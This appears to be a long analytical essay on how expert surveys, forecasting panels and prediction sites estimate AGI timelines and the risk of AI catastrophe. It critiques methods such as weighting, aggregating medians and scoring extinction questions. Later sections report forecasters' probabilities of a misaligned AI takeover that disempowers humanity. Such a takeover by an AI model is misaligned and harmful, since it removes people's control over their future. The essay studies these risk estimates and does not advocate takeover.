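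The 7% is about half of AI Impacts' 15% response rate in 2023, but LEAP involves much more work. Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations. FRI invited 67 superforecasters, and 60 joined. They are paid half as much as the experts and spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey.

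The experts who joined were similar to those on FRI's original lists in age, sex and experience, but differed in two other ways. Among respondents to the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people FRI had set out to reach. FRI's broad definition of these ties includes working for an employer that the movement has funded. Only 8% of respondents worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of the people FRI had set out to reach.

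FRI corrects for such differences by weighting the answers. If 28% of respondents have ties to effective altruism and the target is 14%, each of those respondents counts as about half a person and everyone else as about 1.2. A procedure called raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic after another and repeats the cycle until all of them roughly match their targets. FRI also gives the four fields equal weight, so policy staff, who make up 35% of the experts, account for only a quarter of the result.

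AI Impacts could compare only the careers and demographics of respondents and non-respondents. LEAP's weighting uses ties to effective altruism, which are closer to an opinion about AI risk, so it addresses part of the problem that AI Impacts could not. But it doesn't show whether the economists who ignored the invitation are less worried than those who accepted. Murphy and colleagues found that the weights hardly changed the results of the first three surveys, but those surveys were about matters such as electricity use and drug sales. People with ties to effective altruism could easily disagree with everyone else about catastrophe even if they agree about electricity use.

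The same caution applies to their finding that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff gave much the same forecasts. In the older polls, groups differed mainly in how worried their members already were about AI, and every field has worried and unworried people. With 60 to 120 people in each group, moderate differences would also be hard to detect.

### Asking the same people again

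Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing each survey, or "wave", dropped by 23% between the first and the second, and by another 4% in the third. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The 277 may include some experts who answered only part of the survey, because a 23% drop to 277 would mean that about 360 completed the first wave, and only 339 completed any wave.

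FRI can compare each panellist's new forecast with their old one to see whether they have changed their minds. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for human-level AI became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and part of that change could have come from different people answering, since the second survey covered more conferences. FRI can also score short-range forecasts as they come due, and check whether the most accurate panellists have different long-run views from the rest. But panellists can see the group's earlier results, so their later answers are less independent of one another than their first ones.

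FRI repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question was about how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The wave's AGI question was new, although the title of FRI's summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), suggests that panellists had revised their dates for AGI.

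| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. FRI's percentages for superforecasters in Wave 8 match whole numbers of people only if 53 superforecasters took part, so at least 211 of the 264 were experts.

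Over nine months, about 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The averages don't show this fair amount of movement in both directions. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and ended up with forecasts close to theirs.

### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

For the new question, FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely more than half of the panel is to agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. FRI then asked panellists to assume that this will happen and say when. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.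 Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" in the summary's heading leaves out the assumption. Half of an 80% chance is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance that the panel will recognise AGI by 2050. If the chance rises steadily between the published dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. A footnote in the same summary describes the threshold as "top human performance", which is harder to reach than the 90th percentile.

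Even 2047 is much later than 2033, the year that guests at the 2026 summit on existential risk gave for a similar definition. But LEAP includes many people who don't work on existential risk.

Experts and superforecasters also had similar expectations for the length of software tasks AI can complete, which METR measures by the time a human expert would need. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups' median forecasts were between three and four hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

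This was one of several forecasts that underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by various groups, including LEAP, with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Todd joined the panel himself in August 2025 and calls the forecasts he made there "rushed".

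The forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take a doctoral student days, show how large the errors were. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the problems by the end of 2030, and only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, AI reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the hardest in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. A single event forecast at 20% would prove little, but these errors all underestimated AI's progress.

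Wave 8 came before that September's results, so the panel might now give an earlier date than 2050. Forecasts about mathematics and software may also be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Todd agrees with most forecasters that large effects on growth and employment have yet to appear there.

### A 2% risk, a 10% risk and everything between

In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. As in the tournament, catastrophe meant more than 10% of the people alive dying within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers.

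| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The summary doesn't give the number of respondents. If turnout was similar to that in Wave 8, a few weeks earlier, the medians are based on answers from a little over 200 experts.

FRI describes the difference between the scenarios as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The slow scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so the 2% forecast for 2100 covers another seventy years in which progress could speed up.

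Both rows contain conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event if another happens. A doctor who says that a patient has a 10% chance of dying if an infection spreads has not given the patient's overall chance of dying, which also depends on how likely the infection is to spread. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and r were the chance of rapid progress, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be:

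P = r × 10% + (1 − r) × 2%

| Chance of rapid progress | Overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% |

A newspaper could therefore cite the same survey and report anything from 2% to 10% as the experts' view. These figures are medians, and half of the experts gave higher answers in each scenario, so the full range is wider.

The calculation also leaves out moderate progress. LEAP's first survey described it alongside slow and rapid progress, but the summary of Wave 9 gives no figure for it. If the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 25%, 50% and 25%, the slow case contributes 0.5 percentage points to the total risk and the rapid case 2.5. A risk of 2% to 10% under moderate progress would add 1 to 5 points, for a total of 4% to 8%.

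Even with the middle figure, the sum would not give the median expert's overall estimate, because medians don't combine in this way. Imagine a panel of three experts and only two scenarios:

| Expert | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 10% | 9.05% |
| B | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 2% | 10% | 9.05% |

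The three medians in the middle columns combine to 6%, but the median of the experts' overall estimates is about 9%. The 6% combines B's answers of 50% and 2% with A's answer of 10%, as if one person had given all three. To get the right figure, FRI would have to combine each expert's own answers first and then take the median.

A world in which AI advanced rapidly by 2030 would probably also differ in other ways, such as how fiercely companies and governments competed. An expert's 10% takes those differences into account, so the gap between 2% and 10% includes more than the harm that faster progress would do. FRI claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk. Panellists on both sides did say that rapid progress adds risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one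 killed a tenth of humanity.

Splitting the question by scenario helps when the panel has underestimated the speed of progress. A reader who expects faster progress than the panellists did can give the rapid scenario more weight and still use their 10%. It is unknown whether the panellists judge the danger any better than they judge the speed.

The panel's figures are low compared with the tournament's. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 without assuming any particular speed of AI progress, while LEAP's median expert gives 10% even if progress is rapid. The 2022 figure came from 30 AI specialists, many from circles that worry about AI, whereas LEAP's experts also include economists and people from industry, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2.13% in 2022, which is close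 to what LEAP's experts give for slow progress.

In Wave 9, panellists also estimated the risk of catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put it at 15% by 2100 and attributed two thirds of it to AI. Assuming slow progress, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. Some panellists thought AI would soon play a part in every kind of disaster, which would make its share hard to separate, while others treated nuclear war and pandemics as largely independent of AI.

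The same survey includes a much higher number that could be mistaken for a probability of catastrophe. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A single airliner crash could meet that definition, whereas a catastrophe would have to kill more than 800 million people. Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the event would happen by 2035 if it happens by 2050, which puts the experts' overall chance for 2035 at about 31%, half of 62%.

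In Wave 10, held from 16 June to 7 July 2026, the panel answered questions about AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert forecast an American life expectancy of 95 in 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. For 2050, the median forecast was 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. The panel therefore associates rapid progress with both a higher risk of catastrophe and large gains in health, and quoting only the 10% leaves out those gains.

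### How a share of votes became a 23% chance

Combining the 2% and the 10% requires a probability of rapid progress, which LEAP's first report seemed to supply. In the version published in November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one. FRI used the 23% as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

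FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a forecast of how a vote will be divided, not the probability of a scenario. Similarly, if pollsters were confident that a candidate would win 55% of the vote, the candidate would be almost certain to win, rather than having a 55% chance.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. FRI scored this question by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

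0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The expert should answer 36%, although the probability of rapid progress is 23%. Conversely, with the same expectations about how the panel would vote, an answer of 23% implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If the expert instead expected 95% of the panel to recognise rapid progress when it happened and 5% to report it when it hadn't happened, the same answer would imply a 20% chance. Converting the published 23% into a probability therefore requires knowing what each panellist thought of the others' judgement.

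Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem soon after publication. Bouchard failed to convince FRI at first and asked titotal, another writer on the forum, to pursue it. titotal found that the report contained three versions of the question. In the questionnaire, panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose a scenario. A footnote described their answers as the probability that panellists would choose the scenario, and the main text presented them as the probability of the scenario itself.

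After an exchange with titotal, FRI corrected the report and its announcement. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The figure is unchanged, but it is no longer presented as the probability of the rapid scenario, which is what most readers would want to know.

FRI worded the question indirectly so that it could score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether "rapid progress" happened, but FRI can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that asking people to predict their peers' answers is useful when someone is too stubborn to change their own. Karger also thought the criticism had no large effect on the report, which drew on many other questions. titotal accepted that the other findings stood, but replied that this question came closest to asking whether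 AI will soon transform the world. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that FRI can score.

The answers remained flawed after the report was corrected. The scenario descriptions take up more than three pages of the questionnaire, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving the probability of each scenario instead of the share of votes. Others probably did the same, so the 23% likely mixes answers to different questions.

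Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. People who expected less progress had no lower option and could only predict votes for "slow" as the nearest match. Events have since weakened this objection for software and mathematics, where most forecasts proved too cautious, but not for robots.

FRI's summaries drew another complaint in 2026, from Good Judgment, the company through which FRI recruits its superforecasters. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company objected to FRI's blog post about Wave 5, in which FRI had asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. It said that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views of AI, and that the post gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has its own interest in how its forecasters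 compare with machines.

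## Metaculus: who forecasts on its questions about AGI and extinction

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, and answer its questions, whereas FRI chose the people on its panels. By November 2026, about 1,900 people had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Their combined forecast was 15 April 2030, about twenty years before the median date from LEAP's experts. By October 2025, about 1,800 people had forecast whether humans will go extinct before 2100, and their combined probability was 1%.

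Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists the AGI question among the site's most cited. But forecasters didn't have to be experts to answer it, and a few dozen recent ones can influence the predicted date as much as all the others combined.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Forecasters give a probability for a yes-or-no question and draw a curve showing how likely each period is for a question about a date. They can revise or withdraw a forecast until the question closes. According to the Metaculus FAQ, the site initially hides the combined forecast, called the community prediction, so that the first few answers don't anchor later ones. Once it is revealed, everyone can see it before answering, and experiments suggest that seeing other people's answers makes estimates more alike. The community prediction excludes forecasts by bots by default.

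The community prediction uses only each person's latest forecast. Metaculus numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. For yes-or-no questions it takes the weighted median, and for dates it combines people's probability curves using the same weights.

Suppose 100 people have forecast on a question. The newest forecast has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the oldest about 2.7. The newest 13 forecasts together have just over half of the total weight. If those 13 people say 10% and the other 87 say 1%, the community prediction is 10%, although the unweighted median is 1%. The page would show 10% beside a count of 100 forecasters.

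On popular questions, an even smaller share of forecasters sets the figure. If all 1,900 forecasts on the AGI question still stand, the newest 60 or so have half the weight and the newest 190 have 90% of it. Metaculus' rule of thumb is that about √N people have to forecast or update to change the figure substantially, or about 44 here. When one of the AGI questions had 298 forecasters, its median moved from 2043 to 2039 in a week with fewer than 18 new predictions.

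This is a sensible way to forecast an election, where last year's opinions should count for little. But it means the number of forecasters shown on the page is closer to the number who have ever answered than to the number whose views determine the figure.

Old forecasts also stay in the total for a long time. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster reaffirms it. The AGI question runs from August 2020 to December 2199, so 10% is about 18 years. For the question on extinction before 2100, it is about eight years. Withdrawals can also change the community prediction. In an example in the FAQ, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%. When the second withdraws, the community prediction drops from 60% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

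### What is known about the forecasters

Metaculus does not invite particular people to answer a question, so there is no response rate, and its question pages do not list forecasters' jobs or expertise. The FAQ describes the community as "often inspired by altruistic causes" and lists AI and effective altruism among the site's main subjects. One of the two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other technologies. People who already care about AI risk are therefore probably overrepresented among the forecasters, though nobody has published figures showing by how much.

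Metaculus employs some of its best forecasters as "Pro Forecasters" for particular projects, but its public figures for AGI and extinction come from the open community. Pro Forecasters need high scores and at least 75 resolved questions (questions whose answer Metaculus has settled). In the community prediction, a newcomer who answered today counts for more than the site's most accurate user who answered last month. Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated a second figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records.

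It is also unclear how much thought people put into their answers. A member of Samotsvety, a small forecasting team whose estimate of AI risk is much higher than Metaculus's, gave Metaculus little weight because its scoring rewards people for answering many questions quickly. The same forecaster guessed that fewer than 20% of the people answering its AI questions had put in as much work as it takes to read one long report on the subject. Metaculus also lets users vote on "key factors" that might bring AGI forward or delay it. In October 2025, one of the two factors with the most votes was a joke about an AI studying at an arts university in Vienna. People who vote for a joke may still forecast carefully, but the page is clearly not the work of a panel of specialists.

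### What counts as AGI, and when

There are two main AGI questions. Anthony (2020), presumably Aguirre, wrote the older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges try to tell from conversation whether they are talking to a machine
- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
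- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen in less than 100 hours of play

The second question, from August 2020, leaves out "weakly" and sets harder tests. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has copied it as *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* In Manifold's version, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The same system must also control a robot that assembles a complicated model car, and get high marks on MMLU, the test of knowledge that the tournament asked about, and on APPS, a set of programming problems.

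Neither question mentions jobs, although headlines about "AGI" usually suggest a machine that can do people's jobs. LEAP's definition does mention them, but it leaves out physical work. A system that outperformed nearly every accountant and lawyer but couldn't control a robot could count towards AGI for LEAP and still fail Metaculus' test. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, points out that a system that passed all of Metaculus' tests might still not be able to replace human workers. The two forecasts are therefore about twenty years apart partly because they ask about different events. Some users have also wondered how many forecasters read the criteria and how many answer for whatever "AGI" means to them.

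The forecasts have moved a lot. Over roughly four years, the predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five. In February 2025, the Metaculus forecast for the second question was April 2030, based on 1,499 forecasters. It moved to June 2033 by the end of October and was back at April 2030 a year later. For weakly general AI, the forecast in July 2025 was May 2027, based on 1,663 forecasters. About a year later it was June 2028, and it then moved earlier again.

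| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |
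| November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The ranges in brackets contain the middle half of the combined probability. In the second half of 2026, the community gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive after October 2036, which a headline saying "AGI by 2030" would omit. An article quoting "AGI by 2033" from Metaculus would have been accurate in October 2025 but off by three years by November 2026. The pages show the number of forecasters but not the number of forecasts, so readers can't tell how many people changed their minds.

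Metaculus' dates are not always consistent. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus also had a forecast of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. Counting from September 2027, the date for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the date for general AI, although a superintelligent system ought to pass the general test easily. Adding medians is only a rough calculation. But 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with 1,800 and 1,900 for the others, so the dates came from different groups of people.

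### Extinction from any cause, and catastrophe from AI

The best-known extinction question, jzima (2017), *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, does not mention AI. Its 1% forecast covers extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. The forecast was 2% in March 2024 and has been as low as 0.3% at other times. In FRI's tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was also 1%.

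The figures on AI come mainly from the Ragnarök question series, which began in October 2018. It defines a catastrophe in nearly the same way as FRI does, and several of its questions are conditional on one having happened.

| Question | Forecasters | Community prediction | Middle half | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will humans go extinct before 2100? | 1,285 | 1% | 0.1% to 8% | January 2025 |
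| The same | about 1,800 | 1% | not shown | October 2025 |
| Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct? | 70 | 1% | not shown | October 2024 |
| The same | 168 | 1% | not shown | second half of 2026 |
| Will the population fall by at least 10% in five years, by 2100? | not shown | 33% | not shown | October 2025 |
| If a catastrophe occurs, will AI be the cause? | 384 | 30% | 10% to 66.6% | October 2024 |
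| If AI causes a catastrophe, will the population fall by at least 95%? | 241 | 45% | 13% to 86% | December 2024 |
| The same | not shown | 22% | not shown | August 2025 |

The range for the first question in Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* starts at 0.1%, the lowest probability the site accepts, so about a quarter of the weight was on that minimum. The page cannot show how low the sceptics would go, because someone who thinks the chance is one in a million has to enter the same 0.1% as someone who thinks it is one in a thousand.

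The median also doesn't show how worried the most worried forecasters are. In October 2024, the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. If both figures weighted forecasters the same way, the more worried half must have averaged at least 25%. The number of forecasters has since more than doubled, and the median is still 1%.

Multiplying answers in the table gives a rough chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which no single question there covers. A 33% chance of a catastrophe, multiplied by the 30% in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) for AI as the cause, comes to about 10%. Multiplying that by the 45% in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) gives a 4.5% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity. By August 2025 the Metaculus forecast had fallen from 45% to 22%, which lowers the result to 2.2%. Three groups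 of people answered at different times, so these products are not anyone's considered opinion.

The 4.5% and 2.2% figures are for a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive, so it would be wrong to quote the 4.5% as a chance of extinction. On another question, whether extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, the forecast in October 2025 was 22%. Multiplying 4.5% or 2.2% by 22% gives a chance of extinction of about 1% or 0.5%. These results are compatible, if only just, with the 1% chance of extinction from every cause.

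*Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the person who developed the series, used the Metaculus Prediction to report that the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had doubled from 3.06% in June 2022 to 6.16% in September 2023. The chance of AI killing at least 95% of people rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. The series had received about 5,000 predictions by then. The post also shows how much the method of combining forecasts matters. For near-extinction from all causes together, the Metaculus Prediction implied 3.66% and the community prediction about 12%, and a journalist could have reported either as what Metaculus forecasters think.

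Metaculus asks forecasters when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300. In October 2025, the median answer was February 2046. Only 71 people had answered, all on the assumption that the extinction would happen.

### No score to collect if the answer is yes

Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which fails for extinction in the same way as the Brier score. The main version of this rule, the Baseline score, gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and nearly 100 for a perfect one, and a confident forecast loses far more points if it is wrong than it gains if it is right. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* includes the values needed to compare an honest forecast of 10% with the lowest one allowed.

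| Forecast of extinction | Score if humanity survives | Score if humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85 | −232 |
| 0.1% | +99.9 | −897 |

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% would expect about 53 points from entering 10% (0.9 × 85 − 0.1 × 232) and about 0 from entering 0.1%. The rule therefore rewards honesty as long as both outcomes can be scored, but if nobody is left to apply the penalties in the last column, the lowest forecast always earns the most points.

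A commenter on the extinction question recommended the lowest possible probability for this reason, and called the remark "pseudo humorous". In the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, someone replied that the trick is pointless, since almost no forecaster will be alive in 2100 with a Metaculus account they still care about. Another commenter put a forecaster's chance of this at around one in 10,000. The reply is convincing, but it also means forecasters have almost nothing to gain from working hard on the question. The temptation to forecast low is stronger for extinction within five years of AGI, because if AGI arrives in 2030, many of today's users could collect their points in 2035.

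Forecasters have little scoring incentive to work hard on the AGI dates either. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the planned life of a question and, if the question resolves early, counts the remaining time as zero. If a system passed the tests in April 2030, forecasters would earn points for fewer than ten of the question's 179 years, so even a perfect forecast held from the first day would earn only about 5% of a full score.

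Some of the site's most active users have doubted its figures for existential risk. One cited the lack of incentives, the lack of useful feedback and people's poor judgement of such questions. This user also thought that one of their own comments had "arguably" changed the community's estimate by about 10%, but didn't specify whether that meant ten percentage points or a tenth of the estimate. The weighting makes this plausible. On a question with 300 forecasters, the newest 22 have half the weight, so a comment that persuaded about twenty people to update could change the figure considerably. Another active user agreed with most of the first user's reasons and suspected that some people who talked about forecasting low to game the score were not joking.

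One of the critics also defended Metaculus on the grounds that it publishes its numbers and rules, which makes its faults easy to find, while other sources may have larger faults that nobody can see. The critic took this argument seriously but still advised readers to rely more on other sources for these questions.

### A good record on short questions

The community prediction has done well on questions with known answers. Its average Brier score on questions that resolved in 2021 was 0.108. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and a forecaster who was 88% confident and right 88% of the time would score about 0.108. In an annual forecasting contest with thousands of entrants, the community prediction placed in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. Metaculus reports that events the community gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. Metaculus sells forecasting services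 and chose which successes to advertise, but it also publishes its full track record, where failures would be visible.

This is better evidence of skill than AI researchers can offer, since most of them have no forecasting record. It applies mainly to questions that came due within a few years, though, and one analysis found that Metaculus forecasts become less accurate the longer a question runs. Large movements in a forecast may also be a sign of lower accuracy. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* examined how much forecasts moved in the second half of a question's life. One reader took its result to mean that accuracy was lower where early and late forecasters disagreed a lot, and its author agreed that this could be part of the explanation. On the AGI questions, early and late forecasters have disagreed by decades.

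AI also seems to be an unusually hard subject for good forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls it an "anomaly" in which methods that work elsewhere fail. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it did in September. Between February and October 2025, Metaculus' forecast for general AI moved to a date three years later. Todd thinks almost everyone was underestimating AI for much of that time. The question hasn't resolved, so nobody can say yet which date was more accurate.

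A good record on ordinary questions is even weaker evidence that 1% is the right number for extinction. Checking a forecast that low takes many cases. Among 300 unrelated events, about three should happen if each has a 1% chance, and about nine if each has a 3% chance. Metaculus has roughly a decade of results, none of them for an event like extinction.

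## Small forecasting teams: Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project

In September 2022, eleven members of a forecasting team called Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Metaculus' forecasts at the time implied a risk of about 2–2.5%. In April 2025, five people published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to far surpassing humans within a year. Several newspapers took the year in the title for a confident prediction. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and AI safety researcher, worked on both the Samotsvety forecast and *AI 2027*.

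### Eleven forecasts of an AI takeover

Lifland, Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere started Samotsvety as a team on the forecasting site Foretell (later INFER). They invited people with strong records, mostly from Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site. Some strong forecasters joined through social connections, which Lifland says tilted the group towards effective altruism. A few members are superforecasters, and about five have some expertise in AI.

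Samotsvety (2022) described the event as "misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers did not intend. APS, a label from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, means AI that has advanced abilities, makes and carries out plans, and understands its strategic position. The forecasters had to assume that no other catastrophe would happen before such AI existed. The 25% covers any misaligned AI takeover, including those in which people are disempowered but survive.

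| Question | All 11 | 5 members with weaker ties to effective altruism | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before advanced AI | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes first | 81% | 86% | 45% to 99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |

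Lifland combined the answers by dropping the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 25% corresponds to odds of 1/3. Suppose five people answer 3%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 91.5%. Without the 3% and the 91.5%, the odds are 1/9, 1/3 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of 1/27, which is 1/3, so the combined probability is 25%. The ordinary mean of all five answers is about 36%.

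Lifland calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined. If he dropped two answers there as well, their 14% for takeover comes from three people. The other six must have been well above the whole group's 25%, probably near 38%. The five gave transformative AI a slightly higher chance than the whole group did, but they thought a takeover less likely once such AI exists. Dividing the takeover figure by the one for transformative AI gives about 16% for the five and 31% for all eleven.

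The 38% is easy to misuse because it assumes AGI by 2070. One reader divided 25% by 38% and concluded that takeovers make up two thirds of the risk from AI. Another pointed out that, of those two figures, only the 38% assumes that AGI arrives, and that comparing the 38% with the 31% gives a share of about four fifths.

Lifland asked readers not to "overestimate the precision" of the estimates and to treat them as a few data points among many. He did not publish the members' reasons because they had no time to write them up, though he had explained his own 35% estimate elsewhere. He also said he would trust his team's combined figure less than the estimates of some people who had spent far longer on the question, such as Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

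### Why the figure was ten times Metaculus'

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts cover different events. Metaculus' Ragnarök questions measure deaths, so a takeover that killed few people would not qualify. If most people survived in half of the takeovers, as in Christiano's breakdown, Samotsvety's 25% would fall to about 12.5%, still at least five times the Metaculus figure.

Selection explains some of the remaining difference. Starting from the 14% instead and halving it the same way gives 7%, about three times the Metaculus figure. This calculation is rough because it uses one man's proportions and only a handful of answers.

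The remaining difference may come from familiarity with the arguments. Most of the eleven forecasters had read Carlsmith's report, though some had only skimmed it or watched a talk, and the team discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Lifland thought few of Metaculus' AI forecasters had done as much. He had expected "tons of skepticism" from his teammates, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070.

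But familiarity with the arguments can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration studied them for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. The Samotsvety members had also encountered the arguments in a group co-founded by Lifland, who was already worried, whereas FRI's sceptics had many fellow sceptics around them.

### What the year in *AI 2027* meant

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about a fictional AI company, with one ending in which the AI race continues and another in which it slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario. His co-authors were Lifland; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, who volunteered to rewrite the text. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and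 took comments from over 100 people, but the commenters did not supply the dates.

The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI (their mode), but their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and this person thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027.

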